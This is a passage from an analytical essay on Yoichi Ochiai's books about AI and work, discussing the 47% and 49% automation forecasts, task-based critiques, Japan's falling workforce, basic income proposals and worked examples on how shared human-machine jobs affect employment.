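# Yoichi Ochiai on work and AI: "Work Style 5.0" and "Job Guide for Ten Years Later"

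## Ochiai, Horie and the Japanese debate about jobs and AI

Yoichi Ochiai, born in 1987, is a Japanese media artist and computer scientist who has written several popular books on how artificial intelligence changes work. The two that deal most directly with jobs are *Work Style 5.0* (2020), an update of a 2016 book, and *Job Guide for Ten Years Later* (2018), written with the entrepreneur Takafumi Horie. They appeared while people in Japan were debating a forecast that machines would soon be able to do about half of the country's jobs.

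Ochiai finished his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2015 and that year started a research group at the University of Tsukuba and a company, Pixie Dust Technologies, to bring research to market. As an artist he exhibits several times a year, and he produced null², a mirrored pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka where visitors met digital avatars of themselves. His working life is unusual for a Japanese academic. In December 2017 he gave up his post as assistant professor to head a new research centre at Tsukuba, where his company pays his salary from money he raises from businesses. Yasuo Tanabe (2019), in *ＡＩ、ＩｏＴ時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか* ("How to Respond to the Great Employment Mismatch of the AI and IoT Age"), quotes Ochiai's account of the move and interprets it as a decision to carry the risk himself.

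Horie ran the internet company Livedoor in the early 2000s and later founded a rocket company, Interstellar Technologies. Tanabe found Horie's remarks in the *Job Guide* provocative, perhaps deliberately, and thought Ochiai's remarks were more convincing. Tanabe thought the book would suit young people looking for work.

The books that matter here are these:

- 2016: Ochiai's *これからの世界をつくる仲間たちへ* ("To Our Friends Who Create the World of the Future"), on how to get by when computers take jobs and school knowledge loses its use.
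- 2017: *超AI時代の生存戦略* ("Survival Strategies for the Super-AI Age"), where Ochiai proposes "work as life", without a wall between work and private life, in place of work-life balance.
- 2018: *10年後の仕事図鑑* (the *Job Guide*), with Horie. Ochiai's more theoretical *デジタルネイチャー* ("Digital Nature") came out in the same year.
- 2020: Ochiai's *働き方5.0* (*Work Style 5.0*), the 2016 book under a new title, which he revised after the coronavirus had upset working habits.

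### Digital nature

Ochiai named his research group after "digital nature", an idea he explained in *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* ("From Ubiquitous to Digital Nature"), published in February 2017 in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. Engineers already spoke of ubiquitous computing, the spread of computers into everyday objects. Ochiai (2017) expected a further stage as virtual reality, networked devices and AI matured, in which people could no longer tell whether a thing was virtual or material, or whether they were talking to a person or a bot. He described this change as a move away from human-centrism towards a hybrid of machine and human.

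Some of the laboratory work in the column bears on employment, though that is not the column's subject. Ochiai lists images that people can see and touch, which the group makes with lasers and ultrasound, and research in which a machine steers a person's body through visual cues and electrical control of the muscles. Anyone who accepts his picture will have trouble sorting jobs into those for humans and those for machines. It is more useful to know how people and machines share a piece of work and which of them gives the directions.

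Ochiai applied the idea to society in *Digital Nature*. He expected technology to raise output so much that many societies would adopt a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, or something close to it. Some people would live on it and do short, simple work at the direction of machines. He called this AI+BI. Others would use the same machines to build new ventures with investors' money, which he called AI+VC, for venture capital. Tanabe, who quotes the passage and admires the book, thought the split was too simple and doubted that it dealt properly with inequality or the needs of old people.

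Ochiai also rejected the common idea that AI itself takes people's jobs. In his view, engineers who know AI take the jobs of established experts, as computer scientists move into one field after another. Much of the Japanese debate relied on a cruder picture of machines competing with people.

### The forecast

In *The Future of Employment* (September 2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Maike Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. They took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0.

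They then gave every occupation nine scores for things that computers did badly. Some measured handwork, such as finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Others measured originality and knowledge of the fine arts, or social skills such as negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. An algorithm learned from the 70 labelled cases how the labels varied with the scores, and then produced a number *f* for all 702 occupations. A higher *f* meant a closer likeness to the occupations that the researchers had marked as automatable. The probability of computerisation followed from the formula

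p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)),

so that an *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and an *f* of 2 gives about 0.88. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and employed 47% of workers. Another 19% worked in the middle band, and 33% in occupations below 0.3.

Frey and Osborne checked the algorithm a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half. It scored 0.894 on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect performance 1. That is a good score, but it shows only that the researchers had labelled the occupations consistently, not that the labels were correct. They said nobody could know an occupation's true label until a machine had taken it over. They also made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their calculation left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and new kinds of work, and their time frame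 was loose, "perhaps a decade or two".

The Nomura Research Institute, a consulting and research company, worked with Frey and Osborne on the Japanese counterpart, published on 2 December 2015. Its press release, *日本の労働人口の49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* (2015), estimated that AI and robots could replace 49% of Japan's workforce within ten to twenty years. The comparable figure for Britain was 35%. Nomura ran the same kind of analysis on 601 Japanese occupations, using survey data on skills, knowledge and working conditions, and set the threshold for high risk at 66%. Yumi Wakao of Nomura told The Christian Science Monitor that machines in Britain had already taken over many data-entry jobs that people still did in Japan.

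Nomura also listed a hundred occupations it thought easy to replace, including taxi drivers, bank tellers, general office clerks and supermarket staff, and a hundred it thought hard to replace, including doctors, primary school teachers, graphic designers, copywriters and manga artists. The release carried the same warnings as the Oxford paper: the figure concerned only technical possibility, and Nomura had not looked at occupations in which a computer could do only part of the work.

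These warnings did not spread widely. Koichi Iwamoto (2020), in *AIが日本の雇用に与える影響の将来予測と政策提言* ("AI's Future Impact on Employment in Japan, and Policy Proposals"), complains that Japanese media kept repeating that AI would take half of all jobs and ignored later research. Iwamoto, a researcher at a government economic institute, had asked Osborne about this during a visit to Japan in October 2016. Osborne answered that the study showed only what was technically possible and did not account for new jobs. Iwamoto also blames the scare for Japan's slow investment in AI. His patent counts put Japan behind China and the United States, but they cannot show that fear was the cause.

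### Occupations and tasks

The main objection to the forecast is that it counts whole occupations rather than the individual tasks that make them up. Isamu Yamamoto, a labour economist at Keio University, pointed out in a 2019 article, *ＡＩと雇用（下） 業務高度化通じ競争力向上* ("AI and Employment, Part 2"), that Frey and Osborne treated everyone with the same job title as doing the same tasks, which is untrue. He cited OECD researchers who used data on what individual workers do and found that around 10% were at high risk. He added that even when a machine can do a job, whether anyone buys it depends on its price and on whether managers and staff will accept it.

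To illustrate how the counting works, suppose a company employs 100 accounts clerks, and software can enter invoices and match payments but cannot phone late payers or explain oddities to an auditor.

| Invented group | Clerks | Hours on invoices and payments | Hours on calls and auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Branches | 70 | 60% | 40% |

Software could do 72% of the clerks' combined hours. If anything above 70% counts as high risk, a researcher who assesses the occupation as a whole puts all 100 clerks in that category, while one who assesses each clerk separately puts 30 there. (The real studies estimate probabilities and do not add up hours, but the averaging has a similar effect.) Melanie Arntz, who worked on the lower estimate at the German economic institute ZEW, told Iwamoto that averaging her data by occupation roughly reproduced Frey and Osborne's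 result. Most of the gap between 47% and 10% therefore comes from the method of counting rather than from disagreement about what machines can do.

Even the lower figure puts many workers at risk. The OECD estimated in 2016 that 7% of Japanese workers faced a high risk, compared with 9% of Americans, and Iwamoto calculates that 7% of Japan's labour force is about 4.7 million people. In the invented company, if all the clerks work equal hours, the calls and the work with auditors add up to full-time work for only 28 people. An employer who reorganised the office around the software could therefore cut 72 posts, although the software could completely take over the work of only 30 clerks.

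Japanese evidence from those years was mixed on whether employers do that. Yamamoto described companies that used AI to read and grade application forms from new graduates. They did not reduce their personnel staff, who spent the time they saved on difficult cases and on meeting applicants. He and his colleagues found the same tendency in a survey of about 10,000 workers, who did less repetitive work and handled more complex problems where AI had been introduced. However, his interviews were mainly with companies that had succeeded with AI, and those companies may also be more likely to treat their staff well.

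Iwamoto drew a less comfortable sequence from his interviews with companies. At first, software takes over the dull tasks and everyone is pleased. The company then automates more and trains its people for better work, which he thinks is the best stage for employees. Once machines do most of the tasks, managers begin to cut staff and stop paying for training. He calls this a hypothesis, though researchers at the Fraunhofer institute for labour economics in Germany told him they had seen much the same pattern in the firms they studied. If he is right, surveys taken in the early stages will find workers happy even if job cuts follow.

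### A shrinking workforce

Nomura made its estimate because it expected Japan to run short of workers and wanted to know how far machines could fill the gap, not to warn people about unemployment. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the working-age population peaked in 1995, and the 2015 census put it at 75.92 million. NLI Research Institute (2016) cited a projection that the labour force would fall from 65.87 million in 2014 to 58 million in 2030 if the economy did not grow and participation did not rise. With growth and higher participation, it would fall to 63.62 million.

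In such a country, a machine can take over a job without causing displacement (a person's loss of paid work), because the person who would have done the job may never have been born. Yamamoto told a Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare panel in December 2017 that AI could remedy limited labour supply, according to the ministry's summary of the hearing, *第３回労働政策基本部会（12月5日開催） ヒアリング概要*. In *AIと共存する未来* ("A Future Living with AI"), the Nomura consultant 光谷 (2022) reversed the usual reading of the famous 49% figure, saying that automation could rescue only that share of Japan's workforce.

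But the jobs AI replaces may not be the ones that are short of workers. The fields with the worst shortages, above all health care, are also hard to automate, as 光谷 points out, while demand for office workers, from clerks to middle managers, is likely to drop. A hospital that cannot find carers gains little from software that replaces bookkeepers, unless the bookkeepers are willing and able to become carers.

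Japan also had more routine work left to automate than most rich countries. Iwamoto suspects this is because labour was so cheap that companies had little reason to buy software. In 2017 some 20 million people, 37% of employees, were in part-time, temporary or other non-regular jobs, earning an average of 1,081 yen an hour, compared with 1,937 yen for regular staff. Iwamoto expected companies to switch quickly once software became cheaper than these workers. Based on the earlier decline in routine work in the United States, he guessed that about 1.4 million non-regular workers would lose their jobs by 2025. The estimate is rough because he applied one percentage to every non-regular worker. Yamamoto similarly warned the ministry's panel, without giving a number, that Japanese employment customs had preserved routine tasks and that the losses could come abruptly later.

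Ochiai also started from the falling population, but he used it to criticise uniformity. Fujitsu Journal's *【落合陽一×富士通】「均質化された自分」から脱皮せよ* (2018) ("Shed Your Homogenised Self") reports what he said at a Fujitsu event that year. He argued that Japan had used mass media and modern schooling to make its people alike, which was efficient while the population grew. Now that it was falling, he said, policy, education and infrastructure would all have to change. In a passage from *Digital Nature* that Tanabe quotes, he applied the argument to work. He wrote that schools had trained people to fit large factories, but machines would take over much of the work that called for such sameness, and people would have to produce value elsewhere.

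## The 2016 book and its 2020 update: directing computers or being directed by them

In *To Our Friends Who Create the World of the Future*, which Shogakukan published on 28 March 2016, Ochiai considered what else people could do for a living if machines take over the work that calls for sameness. He returned to the question four years later in *Work Style 5.0*. In *Digital Nature* and a lecture, both from 2018, he explained his reasoning and divided people into those who direct computers and those directed by them.

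### From uniform workers to several jobs at once

In passages from *Digital Nature* that Tanabe quotes, Ochiai compares schooling for the factory age to trimming people into boxes so that society could stack them. A computer with a statistical model of people can work out how each person differs from the standard, so it can stack people as they are, even if they differ like apples and bananas. Ochiai considers this the essence of AI. Employers who have it can coordinate people without first making them uniform, so long years of training in uniformity are no longer worth the time.

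He therefore tells people to look for problems that machines cannot standardise, and to hold several jobs at once, as an investor holds a portfolio. In this kind of work, mental load tires people more than long hours do, so he thinks they must learn to manage stress rather than time.

Expertise also loses its value faster than it used to. Ochiai points out that anyone with some grounding can now use the internet to reach a high level in a new field quickly. He thinks technology already advances faster than people learn, and he recommends constantly updating one's knowledge and having more than one specialism. This advice is weaker than it sounds, because if newcomers can catch up quickly in any field, they can also catch up with someone who has combined two. And a person who learns more slowly than technology changes will fall behind, however hard they study. On Ochiai's premises, good judgement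 about which problem to work on is what is scarce.

### Choosing a problem

Ochiai asks people to separate the question of what needs doing now from the question of what they want to do whether or not it makes sense. Those who mix the two up, he writes, end up not knowing what they want. He has little patience with searching for one's true self, and would rather people take a risk on something useful with the means they have and learn from the results what suits them. His model is the straw millionaire of Japanese folklore, who ties a horsefly to a piece of straw, trades it for something better and keeps trading up.

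In the 2018 lecture, summarised in the notes *White collar workers are agrarian*, he compared office workers to farmers, who do set tasks for a later reward and relieve the stress with festivals. He urged his audience to hunt bears instead, meaning to earn money from something they enjoy, with AI as their weapon. They could start with a second job, ideally one with zero marginal cost, where serving one more customer costs almost nothing.

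For example, an accounts clerk's software might already enter the invoices while she spends her day phoning late payers. She might notice that small building firms pay late mostly because their own customers have not paid them.

- **Does it need doing now?** Late payment costs her employer money, and software has become good enough to spot the pattern in payment records.
- **Does she want to do it?** She enjoys working out why a firm is in trouble but hates the calls, so she would rather build a warning service than a debt-collection business.
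- **What does one more customer cost?** An hour on the phone helps one firm. A program that flags likely late payers and drafts a payment plan can serve another firm for almost nothing.

She tries the program at her branch, uses the results to get a trial at a second company, and goes on to better opportunities from there. She now directs the software instead of making the calls it left over. But Ochiai's two questions do not cover the risk that her employer, which owns the payment records, could keep the program and dismiss her.

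When Ochiai picks people himself, he cares more about the person than the problem. He is a project manager for Mitou, a Japanese public programme for talented programmers, which named him a "super creator" in 2010. Ochiai (2023), in *2023年度PMからのメッセージ* ("Messages from the 2023 Project Managers"), told applicants that he looked for concentration, readiness to act and a deep understanding of the world rooted in information science, and that an untidy portfolio would not count against them. These standards are sensible for choosing a few exceptional people, but they also suggest how much he expects of anyone who wants to work this way.

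### The creative class and tacit knowledge

Ochiai adapts the term "creative class" from the American urban economist Richard Florida, who used it for workers paid to produce new ideas. In the interview *「クリエイティブ・クラス」とは何か* ("What Is the Creative Class?"), Florida (2007) estimated that scientists, engineers, artists, designers and entertainers made up 10 to 12% of the workforce. Including professionals who use their own judgement to solve complex problems, such as lawyers and doctors, raised the share to about 30%, and to over 40% in some Scandinavian countries. Even this broader class excludes most workers. It also includes many of the established experts whose jobs Ochiai expects computer scientists to take, so having a job title that falls within the class would not protect anyone in his scheme.

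Florida traced the idea to his visits to Japanese factories, where Toyota's workers could stop the production line and work out an improvement together. He thought such shop-floor knowledge was very hard to move elsewhere. Much of it is tacit, meaning that its holder cannot fully put it into words. The MIT paper *tacit knowledge and future work debate* describes how engineers install new equipment in a plant and gradually hand it over to workers with less schooling, who come to understand the machines differently from the engineers and have great trouble explaining what they know. People who take orders can therefore know things that the people giving the orders do not, which makes the division between the two groups less clear.

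Ochiai's own writing gives a reason to doubt that tacit knowledge will protect anyone for long. He writes in *Digital Nature* that neural networks can turn images and sounds directly into other images and sounds, without anyone first describing them in words. If so, a machine with enough recordings of a craftsman's skill could learn it even if the craftsman cannot explain it. The Keio economist Kotaro Tsuru, who was not discussing Ochiai, accepted in *The Economics of AI* (2021) that AI's advance into tacit knowledge sets it apart from earlier technologies. Toshiaki Higashihara, then president of Hitachi, made a similar point about factories in a newspaper interview that Tanabe quotes. He said that engineers' skill at removing defects had been the strength of Japanese manufacturing, but that analysis of production data could make quality much the same everywhere.

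*AI時代の人間の強み・経営のあり方* ("Human Strengths and Management in the Age of AI"), by Noriko Arai, Noriyuki Yanagawa and Shinya Ouchi (2016), argued that AI could find a right answer only where people had clearly defined one, and that it needed a great deal of data to learn. This supports Ochiai's emphasis on finding problems. However, the Kyoto University historian Susumu Hayashi, a former software engineering researcher, doubted that this human advantage would last. In *AIと社会の未来* ("AI and the Future of Society", 2017), he noted that the Go program AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, and feared that AI might learn Toyota-style improvement in the same way, because the goal there is equally clear. He added that an AI with market data and instructions to maximise profit might well think of a product like the Walkman. A person would still have to choose profit as the goal, but would not need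 to be good at finding problems.

### The 2020 edition

*Work Style 5.0* came out on 3 June 2020, eight weeks after the Japanese government declared a state of emergency in seven prefectures. That August, the research institute NIRA (2020) noted in *変容する暮らしと働き方* ("Changing Lives and Ways of Working") that remote work had spread rapidly. The new title echoes Society 5.0, the government's name for the stage of society that follows hunting, farming, industry and information. According to the sales description of Ochiai's *Work Style 5.0* (2020), the coronavirus had changed every social assumption, and the new edition addresses what kind of work people should do in an age of AI.

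Tsuru, by contrast, said in a lecture, *with/afterコロナの働き方の展望* ("The Outlook for Work With and After Corona"), that the pandemic had given existing changes a "big push" without altering their direction. In his view, Japan had relied too long on large shared offices and in-person meetings, and its employers already knew they should use remote work and AI more. This view better explains why Ochiai could update his book after four years without starting again.

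Remote work could help either side of Ochiai's division. Someone who no longer commutes has more time for a second job like bear hunting. But a manager who sees only the files an employee sends in may also find it easier to give the same task to software.

### AI+BI and AI+VC

*Digital Nature* extends the division from individuals to society, with some people living on a basic income (AI+BI) and others building ventures with investors' money (AI+VC). Ochiai places the first group inside the system that keeps society running. The second group aims to build something outside that system, using computers to do it with few staff.

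Ochiai writes that the innovators also use the hybrid system of people and machines in which the other group works. So the people with venture capital carry out their plans partly through the work of people on a basic income. To give an example that is not Ochiai's, a delivery rider who follows an app's instructions and the founder of the company that owns the app would live in the same economy, but on very different terms.

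Ochiai thinks computers would restore the variety of life before the modern age while keeping modern efficiency, and he does not present AI+BI as a punishment. Tanabe nonetheless suspects it contains a warning that people who fail to manage their work and stress will have no choice but a life close to AI+BI. He also finds a stern message about personal responsibility in Ochiai's claim that anyone can now start learning at any time, since it implies that those who do not start have themselves to blame.

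Tanabe himself worries about a mismatch between the jobs Japan will have and the skills of its workers, a problem he thinks arguments about the total number of jobs miss. He cites a 2018 forecast by the Mitsubishi Research Institute that by 2030 Japan would be short of 1.7 million professionals but have too many production and office workers. He expected the balance to shift around 2020 and foresaw that people without specialist knowledge would eventually want work but be unable to find it.

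Tanabe's proposals depend less on individual daring than Ochiai's advice does. He wants more practical vocational education before people start work, because he thinks training on the job comes too late. He also wants employees to be able to return to study with help towards the cost and their jobs guaranteed, and companies to bring back retired staff as specialists. A 45-year-old office worker with a mortgage could use such a scheme more easily than she could become a bear hunter. But Tanabe does not show that retraining on this scale would produce close to 1.7 million professionals.

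### Skill or ownership

Ochiai holds that engineers who know AI take the jobs of established experts, so the division depends on skill. Hayashi argued that it depends mainly on ownership, because an AI is a machine that belongs to somebody, and the people or companies who own it take the jobs of those who do not. He published his paper before *Digital Nature* and does not mention Ochiai, but his argument applies directly to Ochiai's view.

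He came to this view after he and two colleagues interviewed AI start-ups in the United States in March 2016. Almost all of the seven firms he discusses told them that they wanted to strengthen workers and had no wish to replace them. Most used existing techniques, some of them straight from textbooks. Hayashi compared their products to a powered suit, which multiplies the strength of the person inside. He believed the founders meant well, and thought that this kind of AI would widen inequality all the same. His formula is

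augmented ability = the person's own ability + the ability of the AI that the person owns.

Talent, motivation and lifespan limit how far one person's ability can exceed another's, but nothing comparable limits how far one person's AI can exceed another's. In an invented example, Aoki has an ability of 12 and an AI worth 5, while Baba has an ability of 10 and an AI worth 500. Aoki is the better worker, but Baba's total is 510 and Aoki's is 17.

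Hayashi used addition to keep the argument simple, though he expected the two parts to reinforce each other. The choice matters for Ochiai's advice. If Aoki could also get the AI worth 500, addition would give 512 against 510, and her skill would make little difference. Multiplying ability by AI would give 6,000 against 5,000, so she would keep her 20% lead. Learning to direct computers is therefore worth the effort if skill multiplies what the machine can do and people can get similar machines.

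Hayashi's own figures give some reason for hope about access to AI. A large installation of IBM's Watson had cost over 100 million yen, but by 2017 smaller packages were available for about a million yen a year. He replied that this was still a lot for a freelancer who had to bid against someone with better AI. He also imagined an engineer who trains a hundred AI "apprentices" and replaces a hundred factory workers. Cheap access would not give those workers their jobs back, because the factory needs only one such engineer.

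The labour economist David Autor, whom Hayashi interviewed at MIT, was more hopeful. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and the people who left the land found other work. Hayashi answered that AI was already in the service industries where displaced workers would look for jobs. The economist Tomohiro Inoue (2025) adds, in *AI失業は深刻化するか？* ("Will AI Unemployment Become Serious?"), that improving the steam engine never made it more like a person, whereas improving AI does. In a later paper, Autor argued that AI could let many more workers take on tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts, though he called this a possibility, not a forecast. Those workers would form a large middle group that fits neither of Ochiai's two ways of life.

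Hayashi admitted that his picture of the future came from impressions he formed in interviews and that he could not prove it with numbers. He also underestimated the technology. In 2017 he saw almost no prospect of an AI that could do mathematical research, which AI has since done. That mistake strengthens his argument about ownership, because the less an AI needs a skilled person to operate it, the more of its earnings can go to its owner.

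### Advice for the few

Hayashi's paper also raises the question of how many people could live as Ochiai recommends. His research group used the term "self-change ability" for the capacity to keep remaking oneself as technology changes. Hayashi associated it with outstanding entrepreneurs, artists, researchers and athletes, and doubted that most people could acquire it or that the economy would need many people who had it. He contrasted this with the American high school movement of the early twentieth century, which prepared a large middle class for factories and offices by teaching reading, arithmetic and communication, skills that schools could teach to almost everyone.

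Even if people are more adaptable than Hayashi thought, a worker is hard to replace only as long as few others can do the same thing. If a thousand clerks build warning services for late payments, each of them becomes easy to replace again. Ochiai could answer that a thousand clerks would notice a thousand different problems, which would fit his dislike of uniformity. But each problem would still need enough paying customers to support the person who found it. In コクヨ ヨコク研究所's report *CREATIVE SHIFT* (2025), Shotaro Yamashita, who heads this research arm of the office-furniture maker Kokuyo, questions the general demand that everyone be creative and asks whom all this creativity is for.

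Ochiai proposes basic income for those who do not join the innovators, which would at least keep them out of poverty. Hayashi had heard something similar from Japanese AI researchers, one of whom asked him why people needed to work at all. Hayashi thought this was the winners' view. He wrote that most people do not want to spend their days on philosophy, and that work also assures them of their own worth. An AI+BI society would still offer some work, but short, simple tasks directed by a machine might not assure people of their worth to the same degree.

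As one remedy, Hayashi took up a proposal by the Harvard economist Richard Freeman to pay workers partly in shares of the robots that replace them, so that they become small capitalists. He also suggested a legal limit on how much work one person may take on, counting the hours worked by that person's AIs. Someone who ran 100 AIs for eight hours would use up 800 hours of the limit. This might spread jobs among more people, but it would also eliminate much of the output that is supposed to pay for a basic income.

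Ochiai partly agrees with Freeman, since he expects societies to share out capital or financial products and make it easier to raise money for solving problems. The passages Tanabe quotes do not explain who would make the owners of AI agree to this. Ochiai dealt with the problem in his own career by becoming an owner. He complained that when companies paid a national university for joint research, the university kept the money and students often worked unpaid. His 2017 arrangement with Tsukuba lets him pay the students in his laboratory a wage.

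## The 2018 Job Guide: which jobs go, change and grow

SB Creative published Ochiai and Horie's *10年後の仕事図鑑*, the *Job Guide*, in April 2018. Only two of its seven chapters sort jobs, the first covering those that will disappear or change and the next those that will appear or grow. The others deal with the move from organisations to individuals and from labour to play, the future of money, Japanese society, and living by one's passions. Horie wrote the foreword, on why people must rethink the overall design of their lives, and Ochiai wrote the afterword.

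Horie and Ochiai look at threatened jobs as a manager would and as someone who makes AI would. Horie has been a manager, and Ochiai is both. The two views can lead to different answers, because an engineer asks whether a machine can do the work and a manager asks whether buying the machine would save money.

Takuya Fujita, a copywriter at the advertising company Dentsu, described the book's main claims in the company's online magazine, Dentsu-ho. He liked the book very much, but he had an indirect connection to Ochiai, whose biographical note in the book lists a post at a Dentsu subsidiary. The clearest example of disappearing work is simple manual labour, which Horie predicts will go. Sports coaches, care workers, security guards and doctors would keep their jobs but share the work with machines. Fujita's own examples of new occupations are influencers and YouTubers, which could not have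 existed before social media and online video.

Ochiai and Horie both discourage pessimism about the future. Ochiai writes that nobody has a second to spare for it, while Horie tells readers not to look back at the past or expect anything of the future. They differ more over whose jobs are at risk. Horie's prediction concerns people who do simple manual work, whereas Ochiai, in *Digital Nature*, was more interested in established experts who lose their jobs to engineers.

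### When AI gains hands

Horie wrote that the AI of 2018 had only "functions that replace human eyes and ears". He expected the turning point to come when it gained "hands", after which simple manual labour would almost entirely disappear. The recent successes that Fujita lists fit this description, since none required a machine to handle objects. A program had beaten a professional Go player, AI-controlled traffic signals had eased congestion in Hangzhou, and smart speakers were selling well.

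Hands matter because most manual jobs combine seeing with handling. A canteen worker who clears trays looks at each one, decides what is rubbish and moves the plates. A camera could identify the rubbish, but the canteen would still need someone to move the plates, and that person can already see what is rubbish. Automating only the seeing would therefore save the employer almost nothing. Once a machine can also pick up plates and wet glasses, it can do the whole job. Such jobs could therefore disappear quickly after years of no apparent change.

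Even then, the robot has to cost less than 1,081 yen an hour, which was the average wage of non-regular workers. Suppose a robot that works as fast as a person costs 10 million yen, lasts five years and needs 500,000 yen of maintenance a year. The total is 2.5 million yen a year. If the robot works 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time job, it costs 1,250 yen an hour, more than the person. At 4,000 hours, it costs 625 yen an hour. Employers would then buy robots first for workplaces that run more than one shift.

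Horie's turning point matters less to people whose work involves no physical handling. An accounts clerk's invoices, for example, may already arrive as files, which software can enter without hands. Tomohiro Inoue, in a book on AI and employment, also saw clerical work as the most exposed. According to *【一流讀書人導讀】《2030年僱用大崩壞》*, 陳's guide to the Chinese edition, Inoue divided work into physical, clerical and intellectual labour, and thought that specialised AI could most easily replace the clerical kind but could not yet replace the other two. He expected the real collapse in employment to follow the arrival of general-purpose AI around 2030, after which 90% of people would eventually lose their jobs. Clerks are therefore at risk before either turning point, while Horie's matters more to cleaners and Inoue's to product planners.

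### Four shared jobs

Fujita calls the near future in the book "half-human, half-AI" and gives four examples of how people and machines might divide a job.

| Job | What the machine does | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sports coach | Measures fatigue and the spin of the ball, analyses the data and issues instructions | Motivating players and dealing with staff, fans and the media |
| Care worker | Detects hazards while moving people in electric wheelchairs | Conversation with the people in care |
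| Security guard | Watches through drones and cameras and reports suspicious activity | Going to the scene |
| Doctor | Compares medical histories and images with tens of thousands of possible conditions | Talking with patients, treatment and surgery |

The coach's job is the safest of the four. Software detects things that no person can see, but people are better at motivating players, and a team needs a head coach however good its software is. Assistants who compile statistics have less secure jobs.

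"Job Guide for Ten Years Later" expects doctors to remain necessary because rare illnesses leave too little data to learn from and a disaster may cut off the electricity. These are good reasons to keep doctors who can diagnose without a machine, but they don't show how many doctors a hospital needs on an ordinary day. Surgery is also manual work, so a sufficiently dexterous machine would threaten part of the work left to doctors.

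The care example depends on manual work as well. Moving people between a wheelchair and a bed, or from indoors to outdoors, causes accidents and takes up much of the staff's time. A wheelchair that detects hazards as a self-driving car does could help with the trip outdoors, but it cannot lift anyone into bed, so a carer still has to do some of the heaviest work. Carers might spend the time it saves on conversation, as in the example, or a home short of carers might have them look after more people.

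Security guards are the clearest example of how sharing a job with machines can affect the number of jobs. Drones patrol in more detail than a person can, and image-processing software scans for suspicious activity. A guard wearing augmented-reality goggles, which display information over what the guard sees, receives an alert and runs to the spot. Trials of these methods had already begun when Fujita wrote.

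Suppose a security company has 20 warehouses close together and now posts one guard at each for a ten-hour night. With the new system, the guards wait at a central point, and each alert takes one of them half an hour, including travel. The average number of guards who are busy at any moment is

alerts per hour × hours per alert.

If each warehouse produces one alert a night, there are two alerts an hour, and on average one guard is busy. The company needs more than one guard because alerts sometimes coincide. Telephone engineers use a formula to decide how many lines they need. The same formula gives the chance that every guard is busy when a new alert comes in, assuming that alerts come at random and that each guard can handle only one at a time.

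| Alerts per warehouse per night | Guards busy on average | Guards on duty | Alerts that find everyone busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.8% |

So the company could cut its guards from 20 to ten if the software often mistakes a cat for a burglar, and to four if it rarely does. The software would not have fully automated the occupation, and each remaining guard would do the work the example describes, but between half and four-fifths of the jobs would be gone. Every improvement in the software would remove more. The company might instead use all 20 guards to protect more warehouses, if enough customers wanted the service at a lower price.

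The remaining work also differs in quality. The coach uses the machine's measurements to decide what to tell the team. The guard goes wherever the goggles direct him, which resembles the short, machine-directed work that Ochiai placed in his AI+BI society.

### Wanting to do something

The second half of the *Job Guide* deals mainly with how to live. On page 218 it says that people can easily beat machines where nobody has decided in advance what to do, because computers lack the motivation of "wanting to do this". The book therefore advises readers to find a niche where computers have no place and nobody else is interested, and to pursue it with a purpose of their own. Fujita connects this passage with the book's advice to make oneself irreplaceable by pushing play until it becomes work, but does not say which of the two men wrote the passage.

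The claim conflates a lack of motive with a lack of ability. A computer that wants nothing will not decide to open a restaurant for people with rare food allergies, but a person who wants to open one can have it design the menu, compare rents and write the advertisements. Its lack of desire does not make it worse at any of these tasks. The owner's motive protects her own place in the project, but not the jobs of the menu consultant and copywriter she would otherwise have hired.

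Most paid work has never depended on what the worker wants. An accounts clerk enters invoices because her employer wants them entered, and software can do the same without wanting to. Wanting to do something is also common. Many people would like to open a restaurant, and customers pay for the meal, whatever the owner's reasons for cooking it.

Inoue's version of the argument is stronger because it identifies an ability that AI might lack. 陳 reports that Inoue expected even general-purpose AI to stop at a "wall of life" made up of human desires and feelings, so creative work, management and hospitality would still need people. A cook who has been hungry and tired herself may judge better than a machine what tired customers would enjoy. This advantage might shrink as the machine learned from many customers' orders and complaints, but it would at least affect the quality of the work.

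Yet Inoue also expected 90% of people to lose their jobs. Desire could give people a lasting advantage over machines even if very few of them make a living from it.

### How many people a niche can support

Fujita answers the worry about money by pointing out that the internet makes it easier than ever to find people who will pay, which is a good answer for an individual. Someone who writes a newsletter about repairing old sewing machines and charges 1,000 yen a month needs 250 subscribers to take in 3 million yen a year before costs. A town might have only five such readers, but Japan could well have 250.

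The share of the workforce that could live this way is limited by how much people spend on niche products. If people in a closed economy spend 5% of their income on them, and niche workers earn the average income, niche workers can make up at most 5% of all earners. People would have to spend half of their income on niche products to support half of all earners this way. Sales abroad could raise the limit for Japan, but foreign specialists would also be selling to Japanese customers. Niche workers could live on less than the average income if they also received the basic income that Ochiai expected.

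The advice also becomes harder to follow once an occupation is well known. Fujita notes with approval that being a YouTuber had risen to the top of rankings of popular careers, but an occupation that so many young people want is no longer one that nobody else is interested in.

Ochiai gave a better example of a neglected problem in his 2018 Fujitsu talk against uniformity. He said that as the population falls, cities and the countryside will grow more different, and a business that works in one will often fail in the other. He imagined a settlement of a few hundred people shrinking to one old man. Nobody would remove the infrastructure that serves him, so the region would have to find a new way to maintain it, perhaps by selling electricity. Few people are working on this problem, and no software company has much reason to solve it. But the old man cannot pay for a solution, so Ochiai had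 to look for the money elsewhere.

### Play, and the people who approve it

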